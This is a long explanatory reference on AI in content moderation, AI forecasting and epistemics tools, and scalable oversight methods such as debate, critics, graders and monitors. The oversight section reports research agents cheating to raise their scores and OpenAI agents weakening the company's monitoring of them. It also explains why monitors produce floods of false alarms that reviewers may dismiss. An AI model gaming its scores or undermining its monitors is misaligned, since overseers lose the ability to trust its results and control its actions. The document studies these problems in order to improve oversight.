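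Average accuracy can also rise without any progress on hard posts. Huang (2025) argues in *Content moderation by LLM* that studies of LLMs pay too little attention to the difference between easy and hard cases. Suppose 90 of every 100 posts are easy and 10 are hard. An old system that gets 90% of the easy posts and half of the hard ones right has an accuracy of 86%. A new system that gets every easy post right, but still only half of the hard ones, has an accuracy of 95%. Meta hasn't published enough detail to show how much of its own improvement came from easy posts.

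The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Meta still has people write its policies and make the final decision on appeals against losing an account, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no model can settle what a platform should allow. But much of the disappointment in the eight cases came from ordinary errors, such as missed slurs, false alarms and irrelevant fact-checks, and better technology has reduced several kinds of them.

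Tarleton Gillespie, a researcher at Microsoft and Cornell University, raises an objection to automated moderation that greater accuracy would not resolve. Gillespie (2020) writes in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, "it is not clear that we should". Gillespie (2023) adds in *The Fact of Content Moderation* that some dilemmas are "meant to be perennially contested". Researchers who try to solve the platforms' problems tend to accept the platforms' definition of those problems and overlook solutions that would threaten the platforms' business.

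This is a fair criticism of how people usually score these cases. Meta, for example, can lower prevalence by changing its own rules. But critics of automation also have to consider that without software, platforms would need far more people to look at disturbing material, or would leave more of it up. EFF, which has criticised automated moderation for years, acknowledges that it can spare moderators some of this material, and now asks under what conditions companies should use it rather than whether they will.

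### Was misinformation the wrong target?

The social scientists Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi question how big a problem misinformation is. PsyPost's *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research* quotes Altay as saying that misinformation is "largely a symptom of deeper problems", such as distrust of institutions and hostility between political groups. The three cite estimates that misinformation makes up only about 0.15% of Americans' media diet. They also argue that the misinformation people consume is mostly what they were already inclined to accept, and that people are more often uninformed than misinformed.

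If they are right, a perfect misinformation filter would leave 99.85% of what Americans read and watch unchanged, and the distrust would remain. Someone might then conclude that the AI had failed, although it had filtered out the misinformation and the mistake was expecting that to reduce distrust.

van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2024), in *Misinformation is a threat to society*, reply that misinformation has clear and measurable effects, and that playing them down is itself risky. A small average can also conceal a lot of harm if exposure is concentrated in a few people or a few days, as with the false posts during the 2024 British riots. And the 0.15% is probably incomplete, because Altay told PsyPost that researchers still know very little about misinformation on television and in memes.

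The debunking experiments partly support van der Linden and colleagues, since false beliefs fell when people heard good evidence, without anyone first repairing their trust in institutions. DeVerna and colleagues' first experiment fits Altay's view better, because human fact-checks helped mostly by raising belief in true headlines. If this is typical, developers who measure only how much falsehood their tools catch overlook much of the possible benefit. Altay's argument applies less well to hate speech or abusive comments, which can hurt their targets even if they are a tiny share of what people see.

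### What old systems can tell us about new ones

Eight cases are too few to estimate how often such promises succeed, even if they were a random sample. If 30% of all promises succeeded, about one in 17 random samples of eight would contain no successes. The cases also aren't independent. Meta or Google played a large part in at least five of them, so one company's change of strategy can look like several separate failures.

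Much of the evidence also comes from software older than today's LLMs. How far it applies to newer systems depends on why the old ones fell short. A classifier that missed hate speech in Burmese because it had too few labelled examples is weak evidence about a model that needs hardly any. Even the problem of rare events becomes manageable if the false positive rate is low enough. The imaginary classifier with a 1% false positive rate had a precision of about 8% when one post in 1,000 was hateful. With a false positive rate 100 times lower and the same recall, its precision would be 90%.

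Problems that came from people's decisions are more likely to recur. A better model doesn't make a platform display a label or a conspiracy theorist start a conversation. But it can make checking much cheaper, and companies may then pay for work they used to consider too expensive.

Some technical weaknesses may also persist. The Oversight Board's October 2026 list of risks includes sarcasm, humour and coded language, much like EFF's 2018 list. However, the Board was repeating concerns from March and gave no error rates, so LLMs may have improved a great deal on all three. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and is preparing a report. EFF says it is not yet clear whether newer AI will make moderation more accurate.

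Running old and new systems on the same posts and comparing their mistakes would be the best basis for a prediction, but outsiders can seldom do this. Perspective closes at the end of December, and researchers can no longer query Grok 3. According to heise online's summary of the Financial Times story, Meta staff had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then had to switch to Meta's own Muse Spark. Some of the published test results may therefore describe a model that Meta no longer uses.

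## Proposals to use AI to improve how society finds the truth

Developers built most of the tools in the eight cases to catch something bad, such as a slur, a fake picture or a false headline. Newer proposals for AI-assisted epistemics (tools and services that use AI to help people or institutions work out what is true) have wider aims. Some would trace a statistic to its source, record which public figures have been right before, or estimate the chance of a war. Forecasting is the easiest of these to test, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. AI has recently become about as accurate as very good human forecasters.

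### Why proponents want these tools soon

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden argued for using AI to improve how society finds the truth. He expects AI eventually to take over much of the work of discovering facts, making forecasts and explaining them to people. But he argues that better technology won't necessarily leave people better informed, because political and selfish incentives already distort what they believe and will persist.

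Finnveden thinks most of the risk of AI taking over comes from "unforced errors". Nearly all powerful people would want to prevent a takeover, but many underestimate the danger. Finnveden's estimate of the probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if people were going to have reasonable beliefs about the danger. Nobody can check that personal judgement, but the general argument doesn't depend on the number.

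There are also two reasons to start early. People whose methods for finding things out are poor can't easily tell which new methods are better, so a bad start may be hard to correct. People may also support an impartial method more readily before they know what it will conclude. For example, a government that welcomed an independent forecasting service might stop supporting it once it predicts that the government's main policy will fail.

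Finnveden would like developers to favour some AI abilities over others, such as the ability to persuade people of true claims over the ability to persuade them of anything. The experiments with conspiracy theories suggest this won't happen by itself, since true claims had a consistent advantage only when researchers told the model to be accurate.

### Forethought's five designs

In December 2025 Forethought described five tools in enough detail to show how each might work.

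"Community notes for everything" would put a short card beside a questionable claim on any website. AI would write the notes, and a classifier would predict which ones a large majority of readers would find helpful. Readers' ratings would still be the ground truth, but a note could appear before anyone had rated it. Forethought guesses that covering a post would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for a post read by thousands of people.

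Raters on X like AI notes about as much as human ones, which supports the first half of this design. Predicting the ratings would reduce the delay, one of the worst weaknesses of X's notes. But X already uses agreement between opponents as a proxy for accuracy, and a prediction of that agreement would add a second proxy.

"Rhetoric highlighting" would mark sentences that persuade but mislead. The software would break a text into claims, fetch the passages it cites, look for problems such as selective quotation, and highlight the most serious. Writers could run the same check on their drafts. Forethought estimates that checking an hour's reading might take 3 million tokens (chunks of text that LLMs process), which would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. That is too much for most people to pay to run it all day, but cheap for a newspaper article with a large audience.

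False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than cost. In Forethought's example, a person reads 600 sentences an hour. Suppose 30 of them are misleading, and the software catches 24 of those but wrongly flags 5% of the other 570. It would highlight about 52 sentences, more than half of them wrongly. A narrower version that only checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence would be easier to get right, because the software could compare the two texts.

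"Reliability tracking" would collect a public figure's past statements and have an LLM check whether the factual claims were right, the predictions came true and the promises were kept. Readers could then see that someone is reliable on one subject but overpromises on another. Forethought says early prototypes exist, and estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

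Many statements are too vague to score, as Muehlhauser found with old forecasts. Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible meanings, giving more weight to the likelier ones, though the average could look more exact than the evidence allows. Forethought also expects lawsuits, rival ratings from people who score badly, and speakers who protect their scores by saying only dull things. It proposes publishing the full method and tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones.

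"Epistemic virtue evals" would test AI systems. One test swaps a detail that shouldn't matter, such as which company a question favours, and checks whether the answer changes. Another checks whether the things a model calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Forethought hopes that journalists will look up the results, though it doesn't expect most people to. It also hopes that developers will improve whatever they can measure.

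Perspective's history suggests that developers would use such tests, but that some would train and test their models on the same measure. Forethought proposes changing the tests from time to time so that developers can't tune their models to pass. This would help, but would make scores harder to compare between years, as happened when Jigsaw retrained Perspective. The testers would also have to check the version that the public uses, since xAI's developer versions of Grok matched fact-checkers' verdicts more often than Grok's public replies did.

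"Provenance tracing" would let a reader open any claim and see the chain of citations, data and assumptions behind it, with a reliability score for each link. If software judges each link correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will judge all ten links in a chain correctly only about 60% of the time. Forethought acknowledges that errors would accumulate, and adds that the system makes most sense at a large scale, so a small early version would give its builders little useful feedback.

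A still broader proposal is the "full epistemic stack". One layer would record observations and where they came from, another would link claims to evidence and counterarguments, and a third would help people decide what to trust. Many apps could use the same open records while applying their own standards of trust. Its proponents acknowledge that many earlier projects were premature and overambitious and achieved very few of their aims, and they think the biggest challenge is probably distribution and uptake. They are hopeful because LLMs can now do the tedious work of reading sources and linking claims to them.

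ClaimReview, the tagging system for fact-checks, was a small step in this direction, but it lost much of its audience when Google stopped displaying the results.

### The first claims of superhuman forecasting

A forecaster gives each event a probability. Researchers often grade the forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

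In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced "a superhuman AI forecasting bot" built on GPT-4o. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) contrasted the bot with election forecaster Nate Silver's earlier statement that superhuman forecasting was 15 or 20 years away.

The evidence came from 177 questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus whose answers were already known. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' own tests and other research, the bot scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952, where lower is better. But the bot beat the crowd only after a statistical correction for over- or underconfidence, which the researchers hadn't applied to the crowd. Its raw score was 0.0999. Another researcher, Danny Halawi, found that the result didn't hold on a different set of questions.

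Testing a bot on past events is risky because it may have access to the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe many ways this can happen. For example, a website may have updated an old article after the event, or the model's training data may run later than the researchers think. The bot then gets credit for forecasting a result it looked up.

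FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticised four papers from 2024 for presenting their results carelessly. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, disclosed that simple superhuman bots would make much of its work obsolete. Live tests supported its doubts, as a team of the best bots on Metaculus lost clearly to a team of experts in the third quarter of 2024, when the Center for AI Safety made its announcement.

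In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* made a stronger claim, reporting results statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of forecasting world events. The Brier scores were 0.108 for the AI and 0.111 for the typical superforecaster. The answers to these questions were also already known when the AI made its forecasts, though the researchers found leaked information in only 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test, but it had just 64 questions and compared the AI with market prices instead of superforecasters.

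### AI draws level with expert forecasters

The best evidence comes from questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. In each Metaculus tournament, expert forecasters and bots answer some of the same questions. The table gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the experts, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the experts did better.

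| Season | Bots' score against experts | Clear win for the experts? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The experts' lead had almost disappeared by 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, so either the bots or the experts could have been slightly better. The choice of bots still matters a lot. In the summer, a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the experts, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten experts also beat every individual bot.

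Results are similar on ForecastBench, a separate test that is updated continually by software. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another LLM combine them.

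Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, notes that even the best forecasters on ForecastBench score much closer to guessing than to perfection. On its scale, a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. LLMs without special tuning score just over 61.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so competes with these systems, rejects the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their answers. Good Judgment's superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which the company says consistently do better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty but admits that the adjustment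 grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

The Metaculus results don't have this weakness, because the people and the bots answer the same questions in the same season. Two tests with different flaws had nearly the same results, so the best AI forecasters are probably about as good as the experts on ordinary short-term questions.

Good Judgment also objects that AI may be copying human forecasts. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the test shows entrants the current market price. One older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had seen and found that none, including Cassi's system and the typical superforecaster, had reliably beaten those prices.

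A forecast that repeats the market price is accurate but useless to someone who can look up the price. But copying can't fully explain how well AI systems forecast, because they have also matched superforecasters on questions that software generates from economic, financial and other data. On those questions, they benefit from looking up many figures quickly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute's July announcement came four months before the central date. The forecast was good, though the institute scored it on its own benchmark. The 2024 announcement of a superhuman bot was premature, and even now nobody has shown that AI is clearly better than the best human forecasters. Silver's estimate of 15 or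 20 years could still prove right, but AI has come much closer in two years than his estimate implied.

### Questions that forecasters find harder

Policymakers usually want to know what a decision would change. A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if some event occurs first, such as the chance of a recession if one party wins an election. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

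Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a policymaker what causes what. For example, if a bad economy makes voters choose the opposition, the economy may well be bad after the opposition wins, even though the opposition's victory didn't make it bad. Researchers can't rerun an election to check, so the institute is testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

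Forecasters also do badly on AI itself. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI solved one of these famous mathematical problems, which carry million-dollar prizes, within months. One miss proves little, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This is a serious gap in Finnveden's argument, which depends on people having accurate beliefs about AI.

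### AI as a mediator

Some disputes are about what a group should do, and no later event will settle them. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* the Habermas Machine, a system meant to help groups find common ground in such disputes. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. An LLM drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members criticised the one they liked best, and the LLM revised it.

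The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views also moved closer together. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

An advantage of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. But software could serve thousands of groups at once, which professional mediators couldn't. The experiment measured success by agreement, so it doesn't show that groups ended up with truer beliefs or made better decisions. A group that shares a false belief may endorse a statement that contains it, and Community Notes has the same weakness.

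### What each proposal would depend on

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that building these tools will soon be the easy part. Two years earlier, the main obstacle was the quality of the AI. Now many useful tools are possible, but nobody has put in the work to build them. As AI does more of that work, Forethought expects three other obstacles to matter more: the cost of computing power, whether people trust and use the tools, and the lack of ground truth for judging the tools.

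The eight cases mostly support this prediction. Better models have solved several problems that the early tools couldn't overcome, such as Squash's poor matching, but they haven't led platforms to display labels or conspiracy theorists to visit a website. The table applies the same lessons to the new proposals. "Contested judgements" means questions on which informed people would often disagree.

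| Proposal | Contested judgements | Human work it needs | Who has to cooperate | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Many, though it shows only notes with wide support | Ratings | Platforms, or readers who install it | Good for notes on X, untested elsewhere |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Many | Examples of misleading text | Readers, authors or publishers | Early versions |
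| Reliability tracking | Few for dated predictions, many for disputed facts | Original reporting and records | Readers or paying firms | Early prototypes |
| Epistemic virtue evals | Some | Test design | AI developers | Developers have used similar tests |
| Provenance tracing | Few for sources, many for reliability scores | Original research and reporting | Publishers and app makers | Little |
| AI forecasting | Few, once the event has happened | News, data and some market prices | Decision-makers | Level with experts on ordinary questions |
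| AI mediation | Many, but it seeks agreement instead of a verdict | Participants | Someone to convene the group | Large experiments |

Forecasting does best mainly because forecasts can be checked against what happens. A bot can make thousands of forecasts and learn from the results without anyone having to agree on what counts as misleading. Finnveden suggests that AI could also write the questions and later check the news for the answers, which would supply far more training data. Forecasts many years ahead would provide too few results to learn from, so Finnveden would look for kinds of reasoning that work over months and hope they also work over decades.

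Forethought puts conceptual research, such as clarifying a philosophical problem, at the other extreme. People can't easily tell a correct explanation from a satisfying one, so a developer who rewards the explanations people like may train a model to be persuasive. Most of the five designs fall in between. For example, software can check whether a quotation matches its source, but people will argue about whether the quotation was unfairly selective.

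Forecasting bots also depend on human work. They read news that journalists write, and some rely on prices set by human traders. If bots became so good that people stopped trading, those prices could become less informative, much as chatbots could get worse if fact-checkers closed. But bots could trade too, and might set better prices than the people they replaced.

Forecasting is also easier to fund over the long term. Companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen already sell AI forecasts. Alexander says that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the makers of the 15 best bots in one Metaculus tournament spent about $1.40 per question. Notes and provenance records are harder to fund because they mostly benefit the public, and technology companies have tended to drop such services. Forethought would start with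 customers who have an urgent need, for example by selling assessments of companies' statements to investors who trade on them.

### Whether a few good users are enough

Forethought recognises that its tools are most valuable if they reach many people, and that most people won't look for them. One solution is to build the tools into platforms people already use. Another is to give them to experts who serve everybody else. Millions of people get better forecasts because of weather satellite data, for example, though hardly anyone reads the data directly.

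Finnveden would focus on AI companies and governments, because their decisions about advanced AI matter most and the companies will have the best models first. On this view, a forecasting tool could be very valuable even with only a few hundred users.

The eight cases give some support to this reply. Moderators at the Times and fact-checkers at Full Fact adopted imperfect tools because the tools saved them work they already had to do. DebunkBot, which relied on members of the public to seek it out, reached few of the people it was meant for.

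Officials may be harder to persuade than moderators. Alexander says it is hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously, and human forecasting tournaments haven't changed how most governments work. Finnveden guesses that this is because professions change slowly and forecasting techniques, though useful, aren't useful enough for an outsider to outperform an experienced professional. AI will eventually have many other advantages over human experts, so officials will have stronger reasons to use it.

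AI could plausibly lead officials to use forecasts more if the obstacle is that forecasts are slow, expensive or only slightly useful. Cheaper forecasts won't help much if officials ignore them because a clear probability would be embarrassing. Accurate information inside an institution also doesn't always reach the public. Outsiders learned only from a leak that Facebook's own researchers thought the company acted on little of the hate speech on its platform.

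Forethought worries that if only a few institutions have the best tools, they could use them to gain money or political power, then use that to stay ahead of everyone else. Finnveden would therefore give AI companies, governments and opposition parties access at about the same time, so that they could check one another. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* leaves open whether it matters more to improve everyone's understanding or that of the people who already think most clearly.

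### Tools that mislead or weaken judgement

Forethought's essays cover the dangers almost as much as the benefits. The simplest danger is deliberate misuse. Forethought points out that if most people learn about the world through AI systems, whoever controls those systems can influence all those people at once. Musk's changes to Grok's instructions were an early, clumsy example.

A tool can also mislead without anyone intending it. Forethought fears that developers will make a tool very good at satisfying a measure that differs slightly from the truth, and that nobody will notice. It also fears that a mediocre tool will become popular early and stay popular by recommending itself over its rivals. Since people in the headline experiments followed a chatbot's wrong verdicts as well as its right ones, a trusted tool with a hidden bias could mislead many people.

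Forethought's main remedy is to let outsiders inspect how the tools work and measure what they do. It suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives could specialise in this, since testing a tool costs less than building one. Full Fact is already doing something similar with chatbots, though its funding is insecure.

Another worry is that people who leave their thinking to AI will get worse at it. Harford compares an AI forecast to an essay written by AI, which may be excellent but teaches nothing to the person who asked for it. When experts and decision-makers work through possible futures together, the thinking they do may be worth more than the final probability. Harford also cites research by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose work identified superforecasters, and his colleagues. They found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

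There is also some evidence that AI can help people forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. The result doesn't show how well they would forecast if they relied on the assistant for a year and then lost it. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some forecasters an assistant for several months, then taking it away and comparing their new forecasts with those of people who never had one. Designers could reduce the risk that users come to depend on the assistant by having them write down their own forecast before they see the AI's.

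## Proposals to use AI to oversee other AI

People can check an AI forecast by waiting for the event, but mistakes in a long computer program or a plan for an experiment may be discovered too late or never. Somebody has to examine the work itself, and developers want to use AI for much of that too. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check themselves, often with help from other AI.

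One reason they want help is that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code, produce more than people can read. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes research projects that agents carried out at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation. Each project produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. Sometimes the agents had cheated brazenly to raise their scores.

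The other reason is that a person may lack the expertise to spot a mistake, even with unlimited time. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but also became better critics. If models' skill as critics keeps up with the difficulty of criticising their answers, AI can help people supervise systems that they couldn't supervise alone.

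### Critics, debates, graders and monitors

In the simplest method, one model writes an answer, such as a piece of code, and a second model, the critic, lists its faults, ideally pointing to the exact line. A person then checks each alleged fault and decides whether to accept the answer. This saves effort because confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it. A person might need an hour to discover that a program crashes when a list is empty, but only a minute to confirm it.

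In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. They take turns presenting evidence and attacking each other's arguments, and the judge picks a winner. Developers can then train the models by rewarding the winner. Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, since an opponent can attack the weakest step of a false argument.

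Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge.

Developers write a rule or a list of criteria, and an AI grader uses it to score each answer or choose the better of two, so a person doesn't have to read most of the answers. Developers then use the results to compare models or as rewards in training. The main risk is that a model trained on a grader's scores can pick up the grader's mistakes, as the history of Perspective, an early AI grader, shows.

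An AI monitor reads an agent's actual or planned actions and estimates how likely each is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system pauses the action or sends it to a person. Monitoring works only while it is on, and ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI said some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

### Debate helps people more reliably than it helps weaker models

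The best-known early experiments used questions about stories that the judges weren't shown. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that human judges answered 88% of such questions correctly after a debate between two models, compared with 60% without one. For weaker AI judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. These gains are large, but the judges lacked access to the text rather than the ability to understand it. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks that year and found that debate consistently beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Debate clearly beat a judge working alone only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

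Consultancy did worse in these studies partly because researchers had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. In an earlier experiment with people as consultants, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent could have pointed this out.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Nat McAleese trained a model to find bugs in code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to those written by people in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring errors. The model also reported some bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

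In 2025 Engels and colleagues studied how well oversight works as the overseen system gets stronger. They used four games, including debate and the party game Mafia, and measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A chess player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent is expected to score about 9%. The researchers then modelled a chain in which each AI system supervises a slightly stronger one. They estimated that, across a total gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate but only 9–14% of the time in the other games. The success rate fell in all four games as the gap grew. Games are a crude model of real supervision, but the results suggest that a method that works on today's systems could fail on much stronger ones.

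Newer experiments come closer to the real problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The questions required expertise and were designed to reduce the chance that judges already knew the answers. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, and judgements made with high confidence afterwards were more reliable. A supervisor could therefore accept the confident judgements and check the rest more closely.

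An improvement of 16 points is substantial, though people still got more than four in ten judgements wrong. The researchers also say that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test gives no reason to think this was more than chance. With weaker AI models as judges, results ranged from significant improvements to declines. These mixed results matter because scalable oversight is supposed to reduce the need for human judges, who are scarce.

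*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is more encouraging about AI judges. It compares three ways for a weaker model to label a stronger model's answers for training: after a debate, after a consultancy, or from the answer alone. It finds that debate helped. The two 2026 papers used different tasks and set-ups, so the benefit of debate probably depends on the kind of question and the judging model.

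### AI agents that fix measurable failures

Some developers want AI to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that learning to build superintelligence safely could require a huge amount of difficult work in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues likewise say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far too few people to pursue the research directions that excite them.

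Wen and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This imitates a future in which people, as the weaker party, supervise AI. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

gap recovered = (result − weak model's performance) / (best possible performance − weak model's performance)

"Best possible" here means the performance of a strong model trained on the correct answers. Anthropic reports that nine agents scored 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

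*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the broadest test so far. It covers ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and tried to reduce it in a small open model. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again.

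Chen and colleagues took several precautions against cheating. An AI monitor had to approve an agent's code before the method could be scored, and any later edit cancelled the approval. Another monitor checked that the code matched the agent's written description of the method. The agents never saw the test questions. A method was disqualified if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. The score was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that achieved nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall.

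The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score on deception and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

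The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. There were only 30 human ideas across the seven failures, or about four for each. But being able to make many cheap attempts is a real advantage of automation. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use at the published rate of $4 an hour per agent, less than the $1,200 that eight hours of one researcher's time would cost. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

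The study shows that AI can make rapid progress on alignment once someone has built good measurements. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry mainly about the rest of the field, where such measurements don't exist. They argue that automated research could produce a badly misleading safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) even if no AI attempts sabotage. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for starting with failures that benchmarks can measure.

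### TASTE and the judgement of research ideas

Benchmarks alone cannot settle which research to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time.

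The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answers 60% of the time. Every other model, including some of the best at other tasks, scored close enough to 50% that the result could have been chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*.

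Some of the models' errors look fixable. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall accuracy of 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is much worse than guessing. On these 18 pairs, the models tended to favor the proposal that better answered the question, though their instructions said not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

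TASTE is also a small test of a quality that is hard to measure, and each model's score has a margin of about 10 points either way. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models couldn't search the web. The answer counted as right is one confident researcher's preference, and nobody carried out the proposed research to check it, so a model that disagreed might occasionally have better judgement.

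Even so, the results suggest that a model's success at proofs, where a computer can check every step, is a poor guide to how well it would judge an open-ended proposal.

### A thousand false alarms for ten harmful actions

Monitoring has a different difficulty. Even if everyone agrees about which actions are harmful, there may be very few of them.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions in a day, ten of which are harmful. A monitor checks them all, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. On average it catches nine or ten of the harmful actions. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000. The table compares this monitor with the imaginary hate speech classifier from the start of this reference.

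| | Hate speech classifier | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful items | 1,000 | 10 |
| Recall | 90% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful items caught | 900 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 8% | 0.9% |

The monitor has higher recall and a lower false positive rate, yet its precision is about nine times lower because harmful actions are 100 times rarer. To make half its flags correct, the company would have to cut the false positive rate to about one in 100,000.

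The monitor can still be useful despite its low precision. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, 1,010 flags take about 84 hours, or a day's work for ten or eleven people. A company whose agents could do serious damage could afford that. At a billion actions a day, checking the flags would take more than 10,000 reviewers, roughly as many as YouTube had before the pandemic. Since more than 99% of the flags would be false, reviewers might start dismissing them out of habit.

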